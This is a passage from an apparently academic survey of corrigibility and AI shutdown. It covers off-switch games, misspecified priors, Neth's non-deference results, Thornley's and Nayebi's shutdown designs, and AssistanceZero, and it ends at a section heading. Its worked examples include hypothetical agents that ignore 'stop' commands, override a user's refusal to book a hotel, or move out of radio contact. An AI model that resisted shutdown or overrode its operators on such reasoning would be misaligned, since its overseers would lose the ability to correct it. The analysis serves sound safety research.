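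This reply is right about the source of the danger, but accepting it removes the proposal's main attraction. People want a working off switch because they expect to make mistakes when they specify an agent's objectives. If uncertainty makes the switch work only when the specification is good enough, designers still have to solve the problem the switch was supposed to let them postpone. Uncertainty could be a useful stopgap, though, if agents remain far from having learned all they can, or if research into human error keeps the agents' models good enough.

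*The Veto Variable* calls an agent settled only if it places no corrective value on human override, either as evidence about the goal or as a remedy for its own errors in pursuing it. An agent that has learned everything about the operator's preferences but expects to make mistakes could therefore still value the operator's veto.

A contact gap makes resisting shutdown less rewarding in one respect. To extend the example, suppose the shutdown order arrives just before the link fails, and the agent still has a probability r of discovering the right product, perhaps from stored records. Staying on is then worth 50 + 50r, before any cost. With r = 0.2, the agent accepts shutdown if h is above 60, whereas with good access to people h would have to be close to 100.

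But deference can also end without the learning that Yudkowsky describes. It ends, on his account, when the agent expects no further useful evidence, and an agent that believes its operator has gone for good expects none from that moment. It then pursues the average of the objectives it considers possible, while still very unsure which is right. If the loss of contact is temporary, the agent still has some reason to listen when contact resumes, though perhaps less than before. By then it may have learned all it can from its records, and it will have seen recent events that the operator has not. Both could make the operator's corrections seem less informative.

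### An objective the designers left out

The agent's beliefs can settle on a wrong objective through an ordinary programming error. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, illustrates this with a game in which the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth

2 − 52θ

where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The operator knows θ and recommends an action, but the agent decides whether to follow the recommendation.

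In 10 per cent of cases, the agent's copy of the formula has a plus sign instead of the minus, and the agent does not suspect the error. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54. Since both exceed 1, it takes the risky action whatever the operator recommends and however much it learns about θ. It loses 50 in 5 per cent of all games, which lowers the average by 2.5. The maximum gain in any game is 2, so the average is negative whatever the operator does.

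Carey then adds an off switch. If the agent may decide whether to obey it, nothing improves, because the faulty agent still expects to gain 54 by continuing. If the designers hard-code obedience, the operator can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the agent does otherwise. This yields 1 with a working agent and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty agent can bypass the point where the operator can stop it, the loss returns.

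Rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown does not reliably solve this. A large reward makes even working agents shut down, and nobody benefits. A reward equal to what the agent would otherwise expect to receive succeeds if avoiding the switch takes a little effort, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, for instance because the agent can use the switch's hardware for something else.

The theorems about deference assume that the agent's beliefs about the operator are correct given the evidence, so they do not rule out these results. An agent with the wrong formula will not correct it by collecting more evidence about θ. Carey chose the 10 per cent error rate for illustration, so his game is not evidence of how common such faults are. His more general point, which does not depend on the rate, is that an off switch should not need a faultless prior and reward function to work, because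 it is for occasions when other safeguards have failed. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works despite large errors elsewhere in the system.

An agent can care about human preferences and still misread a shutdown request. In a hypothetical case, an agent runs a pump that irrigates a farm. It thinks the operator is equally likely to want as much water as possible, which makes an hour of pumping worth +10, or a balance between water and electricity, which makes it worth +2. The pump is actually draining a wetland that the operator wants to protect, so an hour of pumping is worth −50. The designers never thought of the wetland, so the agent gives this objective a prior probability of zero.

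The agent knows that operators make mistakes, and more often when less is at stake. It expects a mistaken "stop" 5 per cent of the time under the first objective and 20 per cent of the time under the second. When the operator says "stop", Bayes' rule moves the agent's belief from 50/50 to 20/80, and the expected value of another hour's pumping falls from 6 to 3.6. Because pumping is worthwhile under both objectives, the agent can only conclude that the operator made a mistake. Further commands bring the expected value closer to 2 but never below it, so the pump keeps running.

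The agent also assigns a higher value to pumping at once (6) than to waiting for permission (5.55), because under its model an operator's answer would matter only if that answer were wrong.

Now suppose the designers had given the wetland objective some probability, and that the operator would say "stop" 95 per cent of the time if it were true. The number of commands it takes to stop the pump depends on that probability:

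| Prior probability of the wetland objective | "Stop" commands needed |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 |
| 0.1 per cent | 3 |
| 1 in a million | 7 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

The obvious remedy, a prior that gives every possible objective some probability, is easy to describe, for instance as a distribution over all computer programs, but nobody can compute with it. Carey expects designers to rely on approximations, which could contain bugs or leave something out. The table also assumes that the agent treats each command as independent evidence. If the agent thinks one misunderstanding could produce all seven commands, it will need more of them.

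Freedman and Gleave are more hopeful. They suggest that corrigibility "may fail gracefully", and that researchers should treat it as a matter of degree. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, the agents that disobey a shutdown order usually pause or gather more information, and are unlikely to go ahead with the plan that prompted the order. However, these agents still consider the true payoffs possible, whereas the pump's agent does not and continues with the action that the operator tried to stop.

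A commenter on their post made the related criticism that irrational operators do little damage as long as the agent knows precisely how they are irrational, and that serious trouble starts when the agent is wrong about this. The reply in defence of the post was that reducing such errors to zero seems impossible without simulating whole human minds, and that it is better to build systems that can tolerate the errors, for example by staying uncertain about which model of human behaviour is right.

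An agent could also watch for signs that its model is incomplete. Under either of the pump agent's theories, three mistaken "stop" commands in a row have a probability of at most 0.8 per cent. A designer could have the agent treat such an unlikely sequence as a warning and switch to a safe default, even though none of its theories explains the commands. Carey discusses an existing proposal of this kind, in which the agent follows the operator for a trial period, checks how well its model predicted the operator's choices, and defers permanently if the predictions were poor.

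His counterexample is an agent that cannot tell two actions apart. The operator always picks the better one. Because the agent records both under the same label, it predicts the operator perfectly and passes the check, but then performs the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, the agent has learned to ignore shutdown orders.

A contact gap strengthens this objection because protection that relies on correction works only if the corrections arrive. If only two commands get through, an agent that gives the true objective a 0.1 per cent chance behaves like one that gives it none. Carey's hard-coded switch also needs someone to use it. Without an operator, a working agent in his game takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one takes the risky action and loses 24 on average. By this calculation, which is not in his paper, the game averages −1.5 with or without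 the switch. A shutdown module could help during a gap only if loss of contact also triggered it and stopping were safe.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

The pump's agent had the right model of how its operator makes mistakes but the wrong list of objectives. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that an agent can't learn either from observation, however much it observes. They model a person as a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes the person's biases. The agent sees only the behaviour and must infer both.

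Suppose the farm's operator switches the pump off every evening at six. He might want it off and act sensibly, want it on and reliably do the opposite of what he wants, or have no preference and follow a habit. All three explanations predict that he will switch it off at six tomorrow, so another year of observation would not help the agent tell which is correct.

Their first theorem shows that this holds generally. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. They combine this with an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show how far an agent could fall short of the best policy. Whatever policy it follows, its shortfall is at least half the largest possible under some reward function consistent with everything it has seen. If the largest possible shortfall is 100, every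 policy risks a shortfall of at least 50.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that this preference does not help. For any explanation, there is another in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. A program can produce this second explanation by adding two minus signs to the first, so the two are almost equally simple. Explanations that attribute behavior to habit alone are also among the simplest.

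The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably more complicated, because it has to include human biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to state how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative support. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest.

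Even a perfectly rational operator can leave an agent unsure of the operator's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies an "inference ceiling" that appears when every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. Suppose the true goal has k equally good actions, a rival goal has m, including those k, and the agent initially thinks the two goals equally likely. After the agent sees the operator take one of the shared actions, its confidence in the true goal is m/(k + m). With k = 1 and m = 2, that is two thirds. With k = m, it stays at one half, and repeating the observation would not help.

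Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". People regularly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose giving agents a minimal set of them. The off-switch game already includes one. It assumes that a fallible operator is more likely to permit an action the better it is, which rules out an operator who always does the opposite of what he wants.

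This is a good answer to the claim that preferences can't be learned, but it depends more on the assumptions. If they are wrong, the agent has a misspecified model, and more data may only make it more confident. For example, an agent that assumes people err at random will mistake daily procrastination for a preference because the delay is repeated.

Counterfactual oversight avoids the problem because the agent only has to predict the operator's decisions, not explain them. The sensible operator and his mirror image give the same orders, so the agent need not choose between them. However, Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers often prefer to learn a reward function because the agent has to work in new environments or outperform people. A long gap is likely to produce situations unlike those the operator has ruled on, where the competing explanations imply different actions.

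In theory, the operator's absence makes no difference to this objection, because the theorem already assumes an agent that knows what the person would do in every situation. In practice, it matters less than it might seem, because when a present operator says the agent has misunderstood, the agent still has to interpret that statement, as it does any other behaviour. The operator's absence does remove the ability to stop the agent in ways that don't depend on its interpretation, such as cutting the power.

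### Whether there is a utility function to learn

The operator may not have a consistent set of preferences for the agent to find. Alexander says he rewrote his article several times while frowning and cursing at the keyboard, and asks whether this reveals a preference for writing and deleting articles. People want different things at different times, and want some things but not their consequences. Whoever programs the agent has to decide which of these wishes count.

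In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) bases an objection on three premises. The first is that facts about what people choose cannot settle what an agent ought to do. The second is that, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, human values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single scale can rank every outcome. The third is that AI systems change the world in ways that alter the meaning of the concepts their designers used. For example, an assistant told to obtain consent might win so much trust that its users agree to things they would once have refused.

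If Berlin is right, the agent in an assistance game is estimating a utility function that does not exist. Spizzirri distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether the person has one. An agent that assumes the person has one cannot represent the second kind of uncertainty, however widely it spreads probability across possible functions.

Designers could respond by letting the agent leave some options unranked. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for such incomplete preferences, although it analyses its shutdown game with a single utility function. Spizzirri accepts that an agent can hold several values without reducing them to one, but he thinks it must still choose by applying a hidden weighting, picking arbitrarily, or asking people about each decision. Asking about each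 decision is impractical for a busy agent even with a working link, and it is impossible when contact is lost, so the objection is stronger when operators are unreachable.

A cautious rule can limit the damage. Suppose the pump's agent now knows about the wetland but has no exchange rate between crops and wildlife. Compared with leaving everything off, its options are:

| Option | Effect on crops | Effect on wetland |
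|---|---|---|
| Pump at full speed | +10 | −5 |
| Pump at half speed | +5 | −1 |
| Use stored rainwater | +2 | 0 |

An agent that acts only when doing so leaves no value worse off than the default would use the rainwater. The crops would get much less water, but the agent would not have to decide how much wetland a crop is worth. Spizzirri could fairly object that the rule also contains a hidden weighting, because it privileges the default. The rule also fails if leaving everything off would kill the crops. Still, it leaves the hardest trade-offs for the operator to settle later, which may be all anyone should ask of an agent acting on its own.

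The philosophical premises are also open to dispute. Berlin's position is influential but not settled, and Spizzirri acknowledges that he has not proved that every fixed specification must fail. Human deputies who lose touch with headquarters also have to choose between conflicting values without a formula, yet organisations still find them useful. For a narrow job, a utility function may be a good enough approximation even if nobody has one for life as a whole.

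Spizzirri allows for this by accepting fixed specifications for tools that are bounded, task-specific and externally monitored. An agent in a contact gap may still be bounded and task-specific, but it is no longer externally monitored. He thinks the danger lies in closure, the moment when a specification stops updating from the process it governs. He credits Russell's design with reducing closure, because the agent keeps revising its beliefs in response to people. By the same reasoning, losing contact closes the specification until the operator returns. How much this matters depends on what the agent does meanwhile. What counts as "enough water" will hardly change in two days at a remote pump, but an agent that deals with thousands of people could change the circumstances in which its instructions made sense.

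### Acting on a wrong model until contact returns

An agent receives less evidence about human objectives while it is out of contact with its operator, so it stays uncertain longer than it would under supervision. It therefore still has a reason to listen to the operator when contact resumes, but this uncertainty does not by itself make the agent hold back in the meantime.

Suppose the original pump agent, still acting on its expected payoff, loses contact for 48 hours. Whether it gives the wetland objective a probability of 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent or zero, it expects to gain between 5.4 and 6 from each hour of pumping, so it pumps throughout and does 2,400 units of damage. When the operator returns, one "stop" is enough to halt the agent that began at 1 per cent and three are enough for the one at 0.1 per cent, but the agent at zero keeps pumping. All three fail the conduct test of control,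 and only the agent at zero fails the recovery test.

Risk-averse planning changes the outcome for two of them. A planner that considers the worst case under every objective with a positive probability would leave the pump off, even if the wetland objective had only a one-in-a-million chance. If that objective had zero probability, the worst case would still be a gain of 2 an hour, and even the most cautious planner would pump. So if the designers have left out the objective that matters, caution during the gap and correction after it both fail.

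The best time to find such an omission is before contact ends. The agent can learn as much as possible while people can still examine its conclusions, including its list of possible objectives. A reviewer who knows the farm might notice that the list doesn't mention the wetland, an omission the agent could never discover from its own beliefs. The agent should still keep some uncertainty after the review, because the reviewers will miss things too.

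## Agents that would not wait, and shutdown designs that need no uncertainty

An agent that can contact its operator and includes the operator's true objective among those it considers possible may still decide not to wait for an answer. It may judge that the operator gives poor orders, prefer not to learn what the operator thinks, or doubt that the operator's answer reflects what the operator wants. The off-switch theorem excludes these cases by assumption. Some researchers therefore try to design agents that accept shutdown for reasons unrelated to uncertainty about objectives.

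### Operators who give poor orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and chooses whether to follow it. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features. Only the operator knows the weights, so the robot treats each order as evidence about them. The operator makes the same kind of random mistakes as the noisy operator in the off-switch game, and β again measures how noisy the decisions are.

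If one of two actions is better by 2 points and β is 2, the operator orders the better one about 73 per cent of the time. A robot that always obeys takes the worse action in the other 27 per cent of cases, however long it works. A robot that estimates the weights from all the orders it has received can use the many good orders to overrule an occasional bad one.

Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage as the extra reward a robot earns compared with one that always obeys. They prove that this advantage is never negative for a robot that acts on the average of its updated beliefs, and that such a robot obeys every order only if the operator never errs. Their simulations used ten actions, ten features and β = 2, where β measures how reliably the operator gives the best order. The simulated robot used a simpler estimate, the feature weights that made the operator's past orders most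 probable. It earned more than an obedient robot and obeyed less and less, until it followed only the optimal orders. The worse the operator's judgement, the more the robot eventually gained by disobeying, although it took longer to learn.

These gains depend on the robot's model including the features that matter. When Milli and colleagues left some out, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. This is probably because extra features give the robot more ways to explain a surprising order, whereas a robot with too few must treat the order as a mistake.

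A robot that ranks actions by a weighted sum of their features may disobey some orders whatever the weights are. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). One of the outer actions always scores at least as high as the middle one, so apart from exact ties the robot never takes the middle one, even when the operator orders it. Milli and colleagues give this as an abstract example, but if the middle action were "do nothing", the robot would ignore every order to stop.

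They suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience, and they test a way of doing so that resembles the trial period Carey criticised. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to obey. If it often would not have obeyed, it is probably missing a feature, so it goes on obeying. This robot did better than the ordinary learner when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

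Designers would have to complete such a trial before a gap in contact. A robot that has concluded it should obey has no basis for choosing what to do once the orders stop. One that trusts its own estimate can keep working. Autonomy is therefore most useful during a gap, but that is also when a feature missing from the robot's model is most dangerous.

### How much uncertainty deference requires

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* separates what the operator tells the agent in advance from the agent's decision to defer. The operator first sends a set of choices between pairs of options, from which the agent estimates how much the operator values each option. The agent then compares a new option with the status quo and either adopts the new option, keeps the status quo, or lets the operator decide. The operator is boundedly rational, meaning that limits such as time pressure add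 random noise to each comparison the operator makes.

Suppose the agent's best estimate is that the new option is better by 2, and the noise on each option has a standard deviation of 1. The paper's formula then gives these values for deferring:

| Standard deviation of the agent's estimate | Value of deferring | Value of adopting the option at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.84 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.87 | 2 |
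| 2 | 2.05 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.36 | 2 |

An agent that is certain expects the operator to choose wrongly about 8 per cent of the time, so it sees deferring only as a loss. A little uncertainty does not change its decision. It defers only when the new option has a substantial chance of being worse than the status quo, because the operator would catch many of those cases.

The paper also reports 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices from the operator. Agents that represented their uncertainty, even roughly, sometimes deferred, while an agent that kept only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, never did. If communication is penalised, an agent without uncertainty will not defer even to a perfectly rational operator, so the paper advises operators who value the off switch not to penalise communication. That advice is hard to follow if the operator is already overloaded.

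### Agents that would rather not hear the answer

The off-switch result parallels an older theorem that free information never hurts. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that this theorem holds only for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real agents can at best approximate it. An advanced agent would probably know this and allow for some chance of updating wrongly. Neth argues that any such chance can make it rational, in some situations, to refuse free information.

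Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes may also refuse it because it could mislead them. This is awkward for designers, since risk-averse planning is one of the main ways to make an agent cautious while it is out of contact with its operators.

In an invented example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.3 and −20 with probability 0.7, staying off is worth 0, and the operator answers correctly 92 per cent of the time. An agent that maximises expected value gains 1.64 by asking and following the answer. A second agent uses a simple form of risk-weighted utility, one of the alternatives Neth discusses. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. After hearing "yes", this agent would act, because it would then value acting at about 0.7. Before asking, it values the whole plan at −1.4, because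 there is a 5.6 per cent chance that a wrong "yes" leads to the bad outcome. It therefore stays off without asking.

The agent in this example only misses a benefit. But suppose carrying on is worth zero and shutting down is the gamble between +10 and −20. The same agent would then prefer not to listen for a shutdown order.

### Answers the agent does not trust

Neth's other argument applies even to an agent that maximises expected utility and always updates correctly. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90, so there is a 90 per cent chance she would want it. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. If Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, asking first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

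Now suppose that her answer is misleading with probability ε. The line may be noisy, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Asking and doing as she says is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

| Chance of a misleading answer | Ask and obey | Ask, then decide freely | Book at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 40 |
| 1% | 40.1 | 40.1 | 40 |
| 2% | 39.7 | 40 | 40 |
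| 10% | 36.4 | 40 | 40 |

Above an error rate of about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better by booking without asking. The third column shows that Rob still has no reason to avoid learning what Alice says, as long as it does not have to obey her. If ε is 2 per cent and she says no, there is still a 16 per cent chance that she would like the hotel, and booking it is worth about 2.8 on average, so Rob would listen to her refusal and book anyway. Rob can therefore value Alice's information without being willing to defer to her, although the two coincide in the original game.

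An agent inclined to act stops deferring when the operator's error rate exceeds L/(G + L), where G is the expected gain from cases in which the action is good and L is the expected loss from cases in which it is bad. In the original off-switch example, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, so G is 8, L is 4, and the limit is one wrong answer in three. Rob's G is 40.5 and its L is 0.5, so its limit is about one in eighty. An agent that is nearly sure of its plan therefore stops deferring at error rates that any real operator might reach. Delay makes this worse, because an answer based on two-day-old information may be wrong by the time it arrives.

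Neth objects that the agent's initial beliefs now determine whether it can be switched off, and the correct initial beliefs are presumably as hard to specify as the correct objective.

### Replies open to defenders

If Rob's beliefs are accurate, a rule that forced it to ask before booking would leave Alice slightly worse off on average. Neth accepts this when the prior is reasonable, but he worries about strange priors combined with permanent consequences, as when an agent is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky orange forever.

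Designers could also make answers more reliable by having Alice repeat them. If each answer is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong only about 0.7 per cent of the time, which is low enough for Rob to defer. Repetition works well when the errors come from a noisy link, but not when Alice is deceiving herself, because she would give the same wrong answer three times. It also needs more contact, which may not be available.

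*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* replies to a list of criticisms that closely match Neth's. It argues that approximate updating is still much better than ignoring uncertainty, and that its model already includes operators who state the wrong preference by mistake. It also argues that an operator has no reason to deceive an agent trying to serve them, though it predicts that deception will arise when several people and several agents interact. It acknowledges that how agents should keep updating in an open-ended world is an open problem.

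These replies make deference more likely in practice, but they do not restore the guarantee. The 1.2 per cent threshold comes from a model that already fully accounts for the operator's mistakes, so modelling them cannot remove it. A defender can still say that uncertain agents will usually defer, but an off switch that works regardless of the agent's beliefs needs a different design.

### Preferences that ignore how long the agent runs

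In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) starts from the possibility that nobody will learn how to make powerful agents want what people want. He therefore looks for an agent that, whatever its goal, shuts down when the shutdown button is pressed, does not interfere with the button, and otherwise pursues its goal competently.

Three theorems by Thornley show why it is difficult to design a useful agent that won't interfere with its shutdown button. Under mild assumptions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. A safe agent should therefore have no preference either way, but the second theorem shows that useful agents tend to have one.

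His example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts, in either a short run that ends in shutdown or a long run. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it also has complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run, it must prefer four facts in a short run to two in a long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent between the two runs in at most 6 of them, so in at least 30 it has a motive to interfere with the button.

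The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose an agent would rather discover five facts today and eight tomorrow than six on each day, and would rather discover six on each day than discover six today and then shut down. It must then be willing to give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. More patient agents will sacrifice more to avoid shutdown, but patience is also part of what makes an agent useful.

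Thornley is exploring a solution that drops completeness. The agent would have ordinary preferences between trajectories, which are full sequences of states and actions, when they are the same length. Between trajectories of different lengths it would have a preferential gap, meaning that it neither prefers one nor regards the two as equal. If an agent is indifferent between two options, a slight improvement to one makes the agent prefer it, but an agent with a gap may still have no preference. The fact-finding agent could have gaps in all 36 pairings and still prefer five facts to four whenever the lengths match. It could also be completely certain that only facts matter.

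Suppose that blocking the button would take time and leave the agent with one fact fewer, however long it ran. An agent that compared its options separately for each length of run would then leave the button alone, because that would be better at every length. If blocking lost it nothing, the gap would give it no reason either to block or to refrain. Designers might add a direct aversion to touching the button, but Thornley doubts that they could be confident in it, because "button manipulation" is a complex concept and nobody can yet check how broadly a trained network has learned it.

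### Putting obedience first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps complete preferences but ranks the agent's objectives, from highest priority to lowest: deferring to the operator, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting side effects and performing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that gains on lower objectives cannot make up for a failure on a higher one.

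For example, suppose that the task is worth anything from −10 to 10, and that an irreversible action scores −0.5 for side effects. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. On deference, which has a weight of 73, an agent scores +1 if it waits and −1 if it acts without permission, so acting loses 2 × 73 = 146 points. It could gain at most 84 points for truthfulness, 41 for side effects and 20 for the task, a total of 145, so it waits. This calculation does not depend on how reliable the operator is or on what each side knows, so the agent waits even in the cases where Neth's Rob and the partially informed file assistant would go ahead.

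Waiting does not guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet his standard of corrigibility and still do harm on average, or do good while violating the standard. His guarantee of benefit requires that the operator switch the agent off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself not be harmful on average. The first condition fails during a contact gap, because the operator cannot switch the agent off.

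Nayebi also extends the result to many rounds, where errors in learning and planning raise the risk of a violation by a bounded amount. But his conditions are more restrictive than they look. Each safety margin must exceed

2 × B × γ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. B is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible task score. The margin for side effects is always smaller than that objective's own weight, and three larger weights also count towards B, so the margin is less than a quarter of B. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below one ninth. This calculation is the author's own, but it uses only the conditions that Nayebi states. It implies that the guarantee covers agents that barely look beyond the next step, which Thornley would not count as very useful. Larger gaps between the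 weights do not help, because they increase B as well.

The underlying difficulty is that rewards add up. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* analyses this problem for an agent that receives a fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown order. If each task is worth up to 10 and the bonus is 25, the bonus outweighs any two tasks, but three can outweigh it. A long enough list of tasks will outweigh any finite bonus, because ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property: enough copies of a small positive amount will exceed any larger one.

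Preferences that lack this property are called non-Archimedean. Under them, no number of completed tasks can compensate for one disobeyed order. The paper uses a lexicographic utility, which compares options as a dictionary orders words. The agent looks first at whether an option obeys the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only when options tie. An infinite bonus for obedience would not work, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 10, so the agent could no longer tell good work from bad.

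The paper recommends building this top layer by hand and learning only the task layer from people's choices. If the training data did not record which instruction the person had given, the agent would learn to favour shutdown or to resist it, depending on which choice was more common. Strict priority suits shutdown because the command is fairly clear, but it works less well for vaguer rules. An agent with "do not kill" in its top layer might refuse to drive at all, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident.

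The task layer still has uncertainty and incomplete preferences. People who must choose between options they cannot rank, such as more crops and a healthier wetland, may choose differently on different days. An agent would mistake this for irrationality and, if it had no uncertainty, would see no reason to defer. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" avoids the problem. Here the operator's values are incomplete, whereas Thornley designs incomplete preferences into the agent. The paper leaves implementing its lexicographic system to future work.

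### When no shutdown signal can arrive

Suppose a survey boat built to one of these designs loses its radio link in a shipping lane. The author applied the three tests of control to this case and got mixed results.

Thornley's boat keeps collecting readings because nobody has pressed the shutdown button, and it avoids other ships only as far as its goal requires. Nayebi's boat proposes a move, waits for approval that never comes, and drifts. It cannot solve this by switching itself off, because its deference score penalises that as heavily as acting without permission. If the lexicographic boat treats its last instruction, to stay on, as still in force, it ranks every option that keeps it on above shutting down, even when it has a fuel leak.

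The designs differ more on non-obstruction. Thornley's boat would not give up readings to avoid shutdown, but it might lose contact while working. If the best readings lie behind a headland that blocks the radio, the boat goes there, because doing so yields more data however long it runs. Nayebi's boat has a reason to stay in range, because it loses points if its switch becomes less likely to work. However, his formula penalises any change in that likelihood, including an improvement, so repairing a dead link scores as badly as breaking a working one. Lexical priority forbids the boat to resist an order it has received, but does not clearly forbid it to avoid receiving one. The December 2025 paper acknowledges that it leaves out time, and that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later.

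All three boats should shut down once a signal gets through, which meets the most basic requirement of recovery. The operator also needs to know what happened while the boat was out of contact. Nayebi's truthfulness objective forbids false reports, but an agent that reports nothing still satisfies it fully, so designers would have to require a record separately. A boat that has shut down at sea may also be harder to correct than one that is still running. Only the design with an uncertain task layer gives the agent a reason to treat a correction as evidence of what the operator wants.

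Before a boat leaves, designers could simulate its behaviour over the longest period it might be out of contact. Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, but argues that checking a fixed number of steps is feasible. The simulated sea would have to be enough like the real one for the check to apply.

The designers could also treat loss of contact as an instruction. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* mentions systems that enter a fail-safe state if no human operator is available, and leaves that transition to the surrounding infrastructure. A lexicographic agent could have such a rule in its top layer, such as requiring the boat to leave the shipping lane and anchor after ten minutes without a signal. No number of readings could then outweigh this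 rule. The designers would still have to choose the time limit and specify another safe state for water too deep to anchor in.

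## Experiments with simulated assistants and language-model agents

The survey boats are hypothetical, and most of the other uncertain agents described so far exist only in proofs or in small grid worlds such as Lavaland. A few researchers have built larger agents that hold an explicit probability distribution over goals. Many more have tested how language-model agents, which were not designed to play assistance games, act when their instructions are incomplete.

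### A building agent that infers the plan

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier experiments with such games used fewer than 20. A human player and an agent build a house together in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, but only the human can see the blueprint. Both players gain a point each time either one places or breaks a block correctly, and both lose a point for each mistake.

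Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points. The human's actions also changed the shared score, so the agent had trouble learning which of its own actions had helped. It held back only because its training signal was noisy, though an observer might have mistaken this for deference. Scoring the agent on its own actions alone made it slightly more active. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this scoring could be dangerous, because the agent might gain by preventing the human from taking actions so that it could take them itself.

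Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go. A neural network reads everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

- promising moves for the agent;
- an estimate of the future score;
- the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house;
- a prediction of the human's next action.

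A search procedure then uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves and chooses the one with the best average score. If the agent thinks a wall block is 60 per cent likely to be right, placing it is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. At 40 per cent it is worth −0.2, so the agent does better to work on something that requires little knowledge of the plan, such as digging the foundation, until the human's actions reveal more.

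They tested the agents on 1,000 building tasks, using houses the agents had not seen in training and a simulated player that imitated recorded human play:

| Agent | House completed | Human actions | Share built by agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Switching off the search during the test made no difference. The trained network had apparently learned the results of planning under uncertainty, which would suit an agent that has to act too fast to plan.

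An agent trained this way also needs a realistic model of people. Simulated players that maximised their score completed about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real participants completed 25 per cent. Simulated players that only imitated recordings of five people completed about 9 per cent. Those that combined imitation with planning came closest to real participants, at 26 per cent, and Laidlaw and colleagues used them to train the agent for their study with human participants.

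Each participant in that study built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in random order. On average, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for an agent trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the human broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

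The agent treated a correction as information about the whole plan, which is good evidence for the recovery test of control. The experiment is weak evidence about how an agent behaves while its operators are out of contact, because the human was present throughout and the game has no off switch. Mistakes are also easy to undo, since breaking a misplaced block wins back the point it lost.

### Making one human action enough

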